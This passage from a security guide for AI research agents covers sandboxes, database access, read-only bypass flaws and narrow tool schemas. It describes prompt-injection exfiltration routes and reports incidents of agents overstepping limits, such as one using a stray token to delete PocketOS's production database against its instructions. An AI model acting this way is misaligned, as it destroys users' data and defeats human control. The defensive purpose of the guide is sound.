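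Limits on time and memory mainly protect the service and the budget. Without them, an injected program could run indefinitely, slow down other users' tasks or do the attacker's computing at the company's expense. Anthropic gives each container one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk. When Claude calls tools from Python, each block of code also has a 90-second limit. OpenAI's sandboxes range from one processor with 1 GB of memory to four with 16 GB. Any of these is probably ample for purchase records. But the limits do little to prevent data theft, because copying a price list takes almost no time.

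### What survives between tasks

If files survive between tasks, an injected program can leave altered data, a modified script or planted instructions for a later task. It can also collect files left by an earlier user. Deleting the sandbox after each task prevents both.

Anthropic's tool starts a new container for each request unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one. Reusing a container within a task lets the agent load a spreadsheet once and analyse it in several steps. But containers can last for 30 days, and Anthropic separates them by workspace, a division of the developer's account. If an application serves all its users from one workspace, the harness must never give one user's container to another.

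OpenAI's hosted sandboxes give each session a separate workspace, where files remain between conversation turns. The service may delete a sandbox after an hour without activity, but it also sends signals that keep connected sandboxes alive, so it is safer for the harness to delete the session itself. OpenAI advises developers who run their own environments to use separate ones for users who must not share data.

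### Connections between the sandbox and other tools

A sealed sandbox can still affect the agent's other tools, because the model reads what programs print. For example, a program could print a web address that contains a confidential price, and fetching that address would reveal the price to the server that receives the request. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, the fetch tool refuses addresses that come from Anthropic's own container-based tools, such as code execution.

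A sandbox that the company runs itself lacks this protection, so the developer has to exclude its results with `url_sources`.

Programs can also help an attacker get past filters on search queries. A program can encode stolen text more reliably than a model can by itself, and the model can then copy the result into a query.

With dynamic filtering, recent versions of Anthropic's search tool run searches from inside the code sandbox by default. The API supplies the sandbox even if the developer didn't include code execution in the tool list. The sandbox still has no general internet access, but its programs can send search queries, perhaps many in a loop. Limits on search therefore have to apply to calls from programs as well as calls from the model. Developers can restore ordinary search calls by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`, but they lose the filtering.

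It would be safer for the harness to save each fetched page as a file in the sandbox without adding it to the context. The model could then write a program to extract the relevant parts. That program would need no network access, and the harness would still check every address. Anthropic measured its gains with a different arrangement, so a developer would have to test whether this one performs as well.

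### Narrower substitutes

Many research tasks don't need a full programming language. The substitutes below are ordered from narrowest to broadest. The last one runs programs that can't make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection.

| Substitute | When it suffices | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator for single expressions | Percentages, totals of a few numbers, currency conversion | Hundreds of rows, which the model would have to copy without mistakes |
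| Function that filters, groups and averages a table | Average prices, late deliveries by supplier, rankings | Methods that the function doesn't offer, or data trapped in a PDF |
| Interpreter without system calls | Simulations, unusual statistics, extracting text that the harness supplies | Work that depends on standard libraries for charts, spreadsheets or PDFs |

The main security reason to prefer these tools is that sandboxes are not always perfectly sealed. The leaks at OpenAI and Amazon came from faults in the environment around the code, and the isolation layer itself can also fail. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that researchers saw an agent break out of Cowork's local virtual machine through a flaw in Linux. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic can't look up a domain name or exploit the operating system in this way.

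Some programmers build a calculator by passing the model's expression to Python's built-in evaluator, which lets the model run arbitrary code. The calculator should parse the expression itself, accept only listed operations and limit the size of numbers, since a short expression with huge exponents can exhaust the machine's memory. A developer who needs an interpreter should start with one that has no access to the operating system and add only the functions the task needs. Deleting dangerous functions from ordinary Python is less safe, because programs can often reach the same functions another way.

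There seem to be no published tests of research agents with these substitutes. The supplier assistant could get its two main figures, average price and the share of late deliveries, from the table function alone. It would need the sandbox if the manager uploaded suppliers' price lists as PDFs or wanted a chart of bolt prices against steel prices. If the table function handles nearly all typical questions in a test without the sandbox, the developer can remove the sandbox, and the manager can make the occasional chart in a spreadsheet program.

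## Why to withhold write access and SQL, and what to offer instead

A sandbox without a network connection can only work on the data that the harness puts into it, so the supplier assistant still needs a way to get the purchase records. The quickest option to build is a tool that connects to the database and runs whatever SQL the model writes. Such a tool can usually change records as well as read them, and even a read-only version gives the agent access to far more data than a supplier comparison needs. Most research agents need neither write access nor arbitrary SQL.

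### Saving the report without a write tool

A research agent needs to save only its report. When the model sends its last message, the harness writes the text to a new file, using a name and folder that the developer chose in advance. Because the model doesn't choose the location, it can't overwrite another file, either by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page.

If the report is too long for one message, the harness can request one section at a time and append each to the same file. The agent can keep working notes in the sandbox, which the harness deletes afterwards.

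Sometimes the user also wants to change a database, such as by adding a new risk rating for each supplier. The agent can then end its report with the proposed ratings in a fixed format. The manager reviews them, and ordinary code enters those that are accepted. This takes a few minutes per report, a small burden compared with the damage an agent can do by changing live records itself.

### Deletions without an attacker

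An agent with write access can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

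Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything else. The agent also had instructions in its prompt not to run destructive commands, but they didn't prevent the request. Crane published the agent's written admission that it had broken these instructions, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

Crane and Railway give conflicting accounts of the damage. Crane wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could recover, and was reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups, but the deletion had made the customer's backups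 look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back. The permanent loss Crane feared seems not to have happened, but rental companies spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on access tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but its setup process made it easy to create one for the whole account, as PocketOS had done. Crane was apparently wrong that tokens couldn't be narrowed, but apart from logins for third-party apps, none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for the production project alone could presumably still have deleted the volume.

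Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and users can undo them until then. Its dashboard already worked this way, but the agent had bypassed the dashboard.

A similar accident happened two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code on February 26 to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates.

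Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file so Claude could compare the two sets. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and then ran the Terraform command that deletes everything listed in the file. The command destroyed a database with two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic snapshots.

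Claude had announced the command and given a plausible reason, so Grigorev let it continue. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

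Documents are at risk too. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Claude had deleted the current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

Another widely repeated story, that an AI agent deleted the edited second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, seems to be false. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported it in October 2026, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but a backup had failed, so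 the producers had to edit the season again.

In the three cases that did involve agents, the data was recovered from copies that the agent hadn't destroyed. Crane and Grigorev were lucky, because they hadn't known their copies existed. A developer who has to grant write access should keep backups that the agent's credentials can't delete, and should test them. Grigorev now has a program that restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a query on it.

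These agents had jobs that involved changing files or infrastructure. A research agent rarely needs to change either, so its developer can avoid most of this risk by leaving out write tools. PocketOS apparently never gave its agent a tool for deleting volumes, but the agent could send commands over the network and found a token that let it do so. Leaving out write tools therefore works only if the agent can't get the same power from a stray credential.

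### Writes that reach other people and later tasks

An agent with write access can also leak data. Willison (2025) discusses a scenario from the security company General Analysis that involves the database provider Supabase's MCP server. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket comes from an attacker and contains instructions to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent complies, the attacker can read the tokens by opening the ticket, without the agent having to send an email or request a web address.

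The agent in this scenario connects to the database with a privileged role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* responds that MCP doesn't bypass these rules and that no customer has reported a leak through it. Supabase also acknowledges that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both descriptions are accurate because the rules were in force but didn't apply to the agent's role.

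Supabase recommends a read-only mode. Willison agrees that this would remove the scenario's outward channel, but still sees an "enormous risk" in giving an agent database access. A research agent with web access could still leak the tokens through its searches and page requests.

An agent can leak data through any place where it can write and outsiders can read. Suppose the manufacturer has a portal where suppliers can see the comments on their own orders. An assistant that can edit those comments can show a supplier a rival's prices without contacting anyone outside the company's systems.

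The support ticket also shows that text stored in a database can act as an instruction when an agent reads it, possibly days after the attacker wrote it. If the agent has write access, a web page it reads can be enough to plant such text; otherwise the attacker needs another way into the records, such as a support form. For example, a supplier's page could get the assistant to add a note to that supplier's record. The note would then look like the company's own data and could influence every later comparison that uses the record.

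Write access would undermine the plan to separate web research and private data into two runs. If the web run can write to the purchase database, it can pass planted instructions to the private run through a field that no person checks. An attacker may not need instructions, because a few altered delivery dates would distort all later reports.

Saved reports carry a weaker version of the same risk. If a later task reads them, the harness should treat them as untrusted, since they may repeat text from the web.

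### SQL as a tool argument

The order lookup takes a supplier and a date range. A tool that accepts arbitrary SQL takes a single piece of text, but that text is a program that can query any table the connection can read, combine several tables, or search for columns whose names suggest passwords or salaries. If the purchase database also holds suppliers' bank details and employees' expense claims, the agent can read those too, even if the developer named the tool `get_orders`.

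Accepting only SQL commands that begin with SELECT, which retrieves data, is not enough to make a database tool safe. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) explains why this check failed in a tool from the company ExecuteAutomation. The check blocks commands that begin with INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, which change data, but a SELECT command can call functions, and some functions do more than return data. It might call a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) that updates records, or a built-in function that ends another user's session. Even a SELECT command that only reads might retrieve the text of queries that other people are running, which can be confidential.

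A list of forbidden words doesn't make SQL access safe, because the developer would have to know every function in the database that has side effects, including the ones that colleagues add later.

### How read-only modes failed

Many database tools for agents have a read-only mode. Several of these modes turned out to allow writes, usually because the tool inspected or wrapped the query and then sent it over a connection that still had permission to change data.

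One cause is a tool that accepts several statements in a single input. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes this flaw in a server that Anthropic published to show how MCP could connect an agent to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For each query, the server did three things:

1. It opened a read-only transaction, a group of statements within which PostgreSQL refuses any write.
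2. It ran the text that the model had supplied.
3. It cancelled the transaction.

Running SQL text inside a read-only transaction works if the text contains one statement. But the library that passed the text to the database accepted several, separated by semicolons. The first could close the transaction, and the next could then delete tables. By the time the server tried to cancel the transaction, it had already ended.

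The fix was to send the text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single command. A researcher first reported the flaw on November 27, 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code on May 29, 2025 and archived the project the same day, but never released the fixed version as a package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. By then, Zed Industries had released its own fixed version.

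The same mistake appeared in 2026. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that `run_sql_readonly`, a tool in the database proxy ProxySQL, checked its input against a weak blocklist and then ran it on a connection that allowed several statements per query. A harmful statement could therefore run if it followed a harmless one.

Another cause is a gap in the filter. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published two bulletins about its MCP server for PostgreSQL. The first, *CVE-2026-85787*, describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs that let planted SQL change data despite the read-only setting. An independent write-up, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, identifies the missing entry as a function that changes database settings.

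The second bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), describes a more serious flaw. PostgreSQL's command for exporting data can also start a program on the database server, and the filter allowed this use in its default read-only mode. An attacker could therefore run operating system commands on the server, but only if the company ran its own PostgreSQL server and the agent's role was a superuser or had permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws. According to the independent write-up, it came out on June 25, more than two months before AWS published the bulletins.

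Forkast reports a bypass in another product, Postgres MCP Pro, whose "restricted mode" was the recommended setting for production. The mode was supposed to make a separate read-only database role unnecessary, so anyone who relied on it alone had no second barrier.

Even a tool with narrow arguments can be open to ordinary SQL injection if it pastes them into a command as text. Akamai found unsanitised SQL input and missing authentication among the flaws in several database MCP servers, including one for Apache Pinot that received the maximum severity score of 10.

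These are probably not isolated mistakes. Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found read-only bypasses in 14 servers in July 2026, including the official one for MariaDB, and sorted them into the same three causes. On PostgreSQL, at least one combination of flaws let an attacker run code on the database's machine. This second-hand account comes from the founder of a company that sells a competing product, and it dates Datadog's study eight months too late. The exact count therefore deserves some caution, but the pattern fits the individual reports.

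### Putting the limit in the database role

According to both AWS bulletins, the strongest control is for the developer to create a database role (an account with its own permissions) that has only the privileges the tool needs. Then "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". If a query to delete an order gets past the filter, PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions and rejects it.

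For read-only use, AWS advises granting the role permission to connect, use the relevant schemas (named groups of tables) and run SELECT on the tables in them. The developer should make transactions read-only by default for that role, but a session can switch this default off, so withholding write permissions matters more. The agent should never connect as a superuser or the database's main administrator, because those accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions.

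AWS still recommends keeping the filter as a second layer. It can reject a bad query early and alert someone, and a gap in it does much less harm if the database role has few permissions. In the more serious of AWS's two flaws, an ordinary read-only role would have stopped the attacker from running operating system commands.

A role with only SELECT permission can almost never write, whatever SQL reaches it, though Vivek argues that it never can. PostgreSQL lets programmers create functions that run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and by default every role may call a new function. If an administrator has created such a function to update delivery dates, a read-only role can use it to change them. The function is then a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The developer should remove the default permission to call functions and restore it only for those the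 agent needs.

Shared connections cause a different problem. Many servers keep a few database connections open and reuse them across calls. Datadog Security Labs points out that an agent with a restricted role can still change a connection's settings, for instance by reducing the time limit to one millisecond. Other users' queries would then fail until the server replaced the connection. Datadog's fix is to close the connection after every call, which makes each call a little slower.

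A read-only role also doesn't keep data secret. The agent can't change the prices in the purchase records, but it can still read them and put them in a web search. To limit that, the developer has to reduce what the agent can read.

### Five substitutes for unrestricted SQL

The table lists five substitutes, ordered from least to most model control over the database. Even the last is much safer than the tool described at the start of this section, because its database role doesn't have write access.

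| Substitute | What the model can choose | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Exported extract, analysed in the sandbox | Calculations on a fixed copy | Every row in the extract |
| Document search | Search terms | Any passage in the indexed documents |
| Fixed parameterised queries | Values, such as a supplier and two dates | Everything the queries can return, if the model tries enough values |
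| Restricted views with row-level rules | Any SELECT query on those views | All visible rows, in any combination, and any function the role may call |
| Free SQL under a read-only role | Any query | Every table the role can read, and any function it may call |

The ranking doesn't account for how much data each option exposes. An extract of the company's entire purchase history exposes more than a query that returns one supplier's orders, so the developer still has to choose the extract's rows and columns carefully.

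With an exported extract, the agent has no database connection. The harness runs a query the developer wrote, saves the result as a read-only file and puts it in the sandbox. If the manager asks about three named bolt suppliers, the file might contain the dates, quantities and prices of their 2,000 orders, but no bank details or contact names. The harness can wait until the web research is over, remove the web tools and then add the file. The drawbacks are that the data may become outdated and that someone has to know in advance which data the task needs.

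Document search suits contracts, inspection reports and other text that doesn't fit in a table. The agent sends search terms to an internal index and gets back matching passages. The index should cover only documents that the manager may read, because a search service often has broader access than the person using it. Suppliers also write many of the letters and certificates in a purchasing archive, and they can plant instructions for the agent there as easily as on their websites. The supplier assistant needs this tool only if the manager's questions depend on such documents.

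A parameterised query is a command that the developer writes in advance, with gaps for values. The order lookup could use this one:

```sql
SELECT order_date, promised_date, delivered_date, unit_price
FROM orders
WHERE supplier_id = $1 AND order_date BETWEEN $2 AND $3
LIMIT 5000
```

The model chooses the supplier and the two dates, and the harness sends them to the database separately from the SQL command. The model can't change the command's table, columns or operation. If it enters SQL as the supplier, PostgreSQL treats the text as a value and never runs it, and either finds no matching supplier or rejects the value as the wrong type. Datadog's repair also used a prepared statement, but it let the model write the whole statement, so it prevented the model from adding a second command but didn't limit what the first could do.

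A manipulated model could still call the lookup for every supplier in turn and collect the full price history. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting lookups only for suppliers the manager named.

A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table. The developer might create one that shows orders from the last three years without bank details, and let the agent write its own SELECT commands against it. Row-level rules can limit a manager to one factory's orders. With this setup, the agent can answer many questions that nobody anticipated, but the setup is easy to get wrong.

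A PostgreSQL view normally reads its underlying tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so row-level rules written for the agent's role may have no effect. The developer can put the row filter in the view itself, or create the view with the `security_invoker` option, which applies the permissions of whoever runs the query. With that option, the agent's role needs direct permission to read the underlying columns, so the developer should grant it only the columns it may see.

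Second, the database needs the user's identity to apply the rules. Vivek advises taking it from the login session, never from an argument that the model fills in. The server should use `SET LOCAL` to store it in a database setting that lasts for one transaction. A plain `SET` can last until the connection closes, so the next user on a shared connection might see the previous user's rows.

That advice works well for fixed queries but is risky when the model writes its own SQL, because a SELECT can change the setting by calling the function that AWS's filter missed. A planted instruction could then make the agent switch to another factory's data. For views, it is safer to give each factory its own database role and have the rules check that role, provided the login can't switch to another factory's role.

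Free-form SQL under a read-only role is the broadest substitute. The agent can explore the database's structure and answer almost any question covered by the data. But it can also read every table the role can read, and a badly written query can slow the database for everyone. The harness should set its own time and row limits, since the model's SQL can change limits that exist only as database settings.

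The supplier assistant needs either the extract or the order lookup, but not views or free SQL. The extract is better if the manager names the suppliers at the start, and the order lookup is better if the agent has to find out which suppliers matter. With the lookup, however, the agent needs both the web and the private records in the same run.

### Questions nobody planned for

Analysts may object that they can't list their questions in advance. A manager who learns that late deliveries have doubled may want to know whether they cluster around one port, factory or month, and nobody has written a query for that. Datadog Security Labs acknowledges that agents often need more open-ended tools than traditional security practice would allow. Experiments by Khoeurn and colleagues also support the objection, since their agents did better without the SQL translator as long as they could look up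 the real table names.

But most of these questions need an unplanned calculation on data that the developer can export in advance. The port, the factory and the delivery date may all be in the same few thousand rows. The harness can load the extract into a small database inside the sandbox, such as SQLite, which comes with Python. The agent can then run any SQL it likes, because it can only damage a temporary copy and can't reach tables that the developer didn't export. This keeps nearly all the flexibility that analysts want, but the developer has to prepare a good extract.

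Some questions will still need data that isn't in the extract. The agent can name the missing data in its report, and the manager can decide whether to run the task again with a larger extract. This is slower than letting the agent query the database directly, and it will annoy people who ask such questions every day. If the same data is repeatedly missing, the developer can add a column or write another fixed query.

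Free SQL on a company database is justified when the questions are unpredictable and the data is too large, or changes too quickly, to copy for each task. The case is strongest when the user is a data analyst who already has permission to run the same queries by hand and can check the SQL behind a surprising result. The agent's database role should then have no more access than the analyst, and preferably less. The run should have no web search, page fetching or other way to send data out. If possible, the agent should query a replica, a continuously updated copy of the database, so that slow queries don't hold up the company's other work.

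Public data needs less caution. A copy of national trade statistics contains no secrets for an agent to leak, so a read-only role and a time limit are probably enough. A customer support database needs much more caution, because strangers write many of the entries and it may also hold credentials. Fixed queries are worth the inconvenience there, even for experienced analysts.

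## Narrow function schemas

The order lookup is safer than free SQL because the model can only fill in a few values. Developers can restrict any tool this way through its function schema, the formal description of the tool's name, its arguments and their allowed values. If no argument can hold an outside address, a planted instruction can't make the model write a valid call that contains one. This protects the user only if ordinary code rejects calls that don't fit the schema.

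### Who enforces the schema

Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data. The harness sends the schema to the model along with the tool's description, and the model writes its call in JSON. If nothing enforces the schema, the model will usually follow it but may omit an argument or invent one.

Constrained generation makes the model's calls fit the schema. A model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The service that runs the model rules out the tokens that would break the schema and chooses among the rest. If an argument must be either "prices" or "deliveries", the model can't write "salaries" there. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a `strict` setting that does this for Claude, and OpenAI has a setting with the same name.

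Strict schema enforcement helps prevent malformed calls, but it has too many gaps to serve as a security limit. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, one of its two interfaces leaves strict mode off by default. The other tries to use it but falls back to best effort if it can't convert the schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* adds that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens. Vendors also support different parts of JSON Schema. OpenAI can enforce a numeric range during generation, whereas AWS lists numeric ranges and text lengths among the features its service doesn't support.

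The reliable time to check a call is after the model has written it. The model can't run the developer's function itself, so the harness can compare every call with the full schema before acting on it. The tool's server should check again, because other programs may call it too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July version of the standard, requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. Android Developers advises against relying on the model to decide whether to allow an action.

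*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gives evidence for checking tool permissions outside the model. In its experiments, models didn't reliably obey when given an explicit list of permitted tools and told not to use any others. Adding a proxy that hid forbidden tools from the model and checked each call reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

### Ways to narrow a function

**One operation per function.** A function whose `action` argument accepts "read", "update" or "delete" gives the model all three abilities when it may need only one. With separate functions, the developer can leave out the ones it doesn't need. OpenAI's related advice, meant to improve accuracy, is to design arguments that cannot express an invalid state. For example, separate `on` and `off` arguments for a light switch would allow a call that sets both, which a single argument with two values prevents.

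**Enumerated values.** A schema can restrict an argument to a fixed list of values. The harness can generate this list for each run, for example from the suppliers the manager named.

A web address or file path that the model composes can point almost anywhere, whereas an identifier such as `ord_7f3a` is valid only on the server that issued it. Identifiers have become more important in MCP since July 2026, when the standard dropped built-in sessions. Model Context Protocol (2026) now advises servers that need to keep state between calls to return an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument.

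The specification warns that, where users log in, a handle is "a name, not a capability". Holding one of Hardy's capabilities gave permission to use the object, but a handle is ordinary text that a model can copy from anywhere, including a planted instruction. The server therefore has to check on every call that the current user may access the object. If the server has no login, anyone with the handle can use the object, so the handle should be long, random and valid for a limited time.

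If supplier numbers consist of an S and five digits, the schema can require the pattern `^S[0-9]{5}$`. Without the `^` and `$`, JSON Schema accepts any text that contains a supplier number, even if a page of confidential prices follows it. Length limits help with arguments that have to remain free text.

**Values filled in by the harness.** OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values their program already knows. If a user has already selected an order in a menu, the model doesn't need to give a refund function the order number, because the program can add it. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce mistakes, but it also prevents a planted instruction from changing the value. The user's identity is the most important value to fill in this way. The function should also run with that user's permissions, as Android Developers recommends, not an administrator's.

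**Smaller return values.** A lookup that returns dates and prices but no bank details leaves less for an attacker to steal later in the run. MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, which its server must follow and the harness should check. Narrow outputs also leave less room for planted instructions. A supplier could write instructions into a delivery note but not into a number or a date, so the lookup should leave out such notes unless the task needs them.

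### OpenAI's search-and-fetch interface

OpenAI's interface for research data relies on identifiers that the server issues. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* tells developers to provide two read-only functions if they want their server to work with ChatGPT's deep research.

| Function | Argument | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | One query, as text | A list of results, each with an identifier, a title and a web address |
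| `fetch` | One identifier from the results | The document's identifier, title, full text and web address, with optional metadata |

Suppose the manufacturer keeps its inspection reports on such a server. The assistant searches for reports of thread defects, receives a list that includes `doc-17`, and fetches that document. The web address in the results is for citations, and the assistant doesn't pass it to `fetch`. A planted instruction therefore can't make the assistant contact an attacker's site through `fetch`, as it could with a general page fetcher. It can't make the assistant change a document either, because neither function has an argument for new content.

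The schema describes the identifier only as text, so it doesn't guarantee that the identifier came from a search. The server has to reject identifiers it doesn't recognise and check that the user is allowed to read the document. The harness could also restrict the agent to identifiers that `search` has returned in the current run. The agent could still get any document it needs by searching for it first.

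OpenAI's earlier research models didn't support human approval for these calls. The company considered approval less useful here because both functions only read data. The example in the newer guide also skips approval, but the guide recommends keeping it for tools that can change data or have other serious consequences.

This reasoning addresses damage to records but not leaks of private data, because the query is free text that goes to whoever runs the server. A hostile server could use the next query to collect customer details, a risk OpenAI describes in its warning about search tools. Skipping approval is therefore sensible when the company runs the server or has audited it.

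### A general web request and a supplier lookup

Suppose a software company runs the supplier assistant for several manufacturers and keeps all their purchase records in one system, which programs access through web requests. The quickest solution would be a general web-request function, with the harness adding the company's credentials to internal requests:

```json
{
  "name": "web_request",
  "parameters": {
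    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "method": {"type": "string"},
      "url": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["method", "url", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A narrower version of the order lookup has two enumerated arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "get_supplier_record",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
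      "supplier": {"type": "string", "enum": ["S10482", "S20917", "S31156"]},
      "record": {"type": "string", "enum": ["prices", "deliveries"]}
    },
    "required": ["supplier", "record"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The harness fills the first list with the three suppliers the manager named. It takes the manufacturer's identity from the login and sets the date range itself. The last line of the schema forbids extra arguments. The model can therefore make only six different valid calls, whereas `web_request` accepts almost any text in each of its three arguments.

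A supplier's web page might contain instructions to do any of the following:

| Injected request | With `web_request` | With `get_supplier_record` |
|---|---|---|
| Send a purchase record to an outside server | Valid: the server's address goes in `url` and the record in `body` | Impossible: no argument can hold an address or a record |
| Read another customer's records | Valid: the other customer's number goes in an internal address | Impossible: the harness chooses the customer |
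| Delete an order | Valid: `method` accepts a delete command | Impossible: the function only reads |

"Impossible" here means no valid call would do what the attacker wants. The model might still write an invalid call, but the harness would reject it.

A developer could make `web_request` safer by allowing only read requests to a few domains. But a read request can still carry a stolen record in its URL, and the schema doesn't distinguish one customer's records from another's. Each further rule makes the general function more like the narrow lookup but adds another place for mistakes.

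Even with a narrow schema, the lookup's code should pass its values to the database through a parameterised query and check the customer's identity. The schema also doesn't restrict the other tools, so the model could still copy a price from a lookup result into a web search.

### Progent's rules for arguments

A fixed schema is often too broad for a particular task. An email assistant may need to write to any colleague in general, but only to Alice in one task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds restrictions for each task through a policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. Ordinary code, based on JSON Schema, checks every call. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

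A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As tools return results, the model can propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows. Progent adopts a proposed policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the current one blocks. An SMT solver checks this by determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Any change that fails this check needs approval, either from a person or under a predefined rule.

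In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list sent by email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so adding tools for reading emails and posting messages to the policy requires approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose a rule that permits this, the solver detects that the rule would expand the policy, and the approver can reject it.

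Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

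On AgentDojo, the initial policy accounted for most of the reduction in the attack success rate, lowering it to 2.5% without any updates. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools that a task seemed not to need, let more attacks through and interfered more with legitimate tasks. Because it didn't check a tool's arguments, it had to either block the tool completely or allow every use of it.

Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so these results don't test Progent's guarantee against unapproved expansions. The 1.0% also depends on how well the model judged which permissions to add. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews might be manageable.

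Progent worked less well with smaller models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and had each model write its own policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 16.7% to 4.9%, but at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2%, probably because the larger models also followed planted instructions more often.

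Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the function schemas without asking a model. It treats recipients, amounts, identifiers and web addresses as arguments that carry authority, and each must exactly match a value in the user's request unless the user confirms it. The model must also commit to every call that changes something before it reads any tool results. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute most of that loss to poor planning by the small models.

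### Read-only calls and argument rules

These defences focus on calls that change something, whereas a research agent mostly searches and reads. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent always allowed reading tools that Shi and colleagues considered non-sensitive. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that checks where each sensitive argument's value came from but lets all read-only calls through. For a research agent, such exemptions could leave the main route for sending data out unguarded.

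Xu and colleagues tested this weakness by planting instructions that told the agent to request an attacker's web address with a read-only tool. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts without a defence, in 21 with Progent and in none with CapLite, which checks the destination of read requests too.

CapLite's rule would be too strict for web research, though. The supplier assistant could open only addresses the manager had typed, unless it asked about each page it found. Accepting addresses from a public index or search results works better for research.

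A more flexible approach sets a separate rule for each argument. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes this for email, where text from a web page may fill the message body but may not determine the recipient. The equivalent rule for the order lookup would let web pages influence which type of record the agent reads, but never which customer's record.

### Free text and wrong choices

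Some arguments have to remain free text, and a narrow schema does little to protect them. For example, CapLite leaves the wording of messages unconstrained. OpenAI lets developers impose a grammar on free text, which works for a timestamp, but they can't use a grammar to check whether a search query reveals something confidential.

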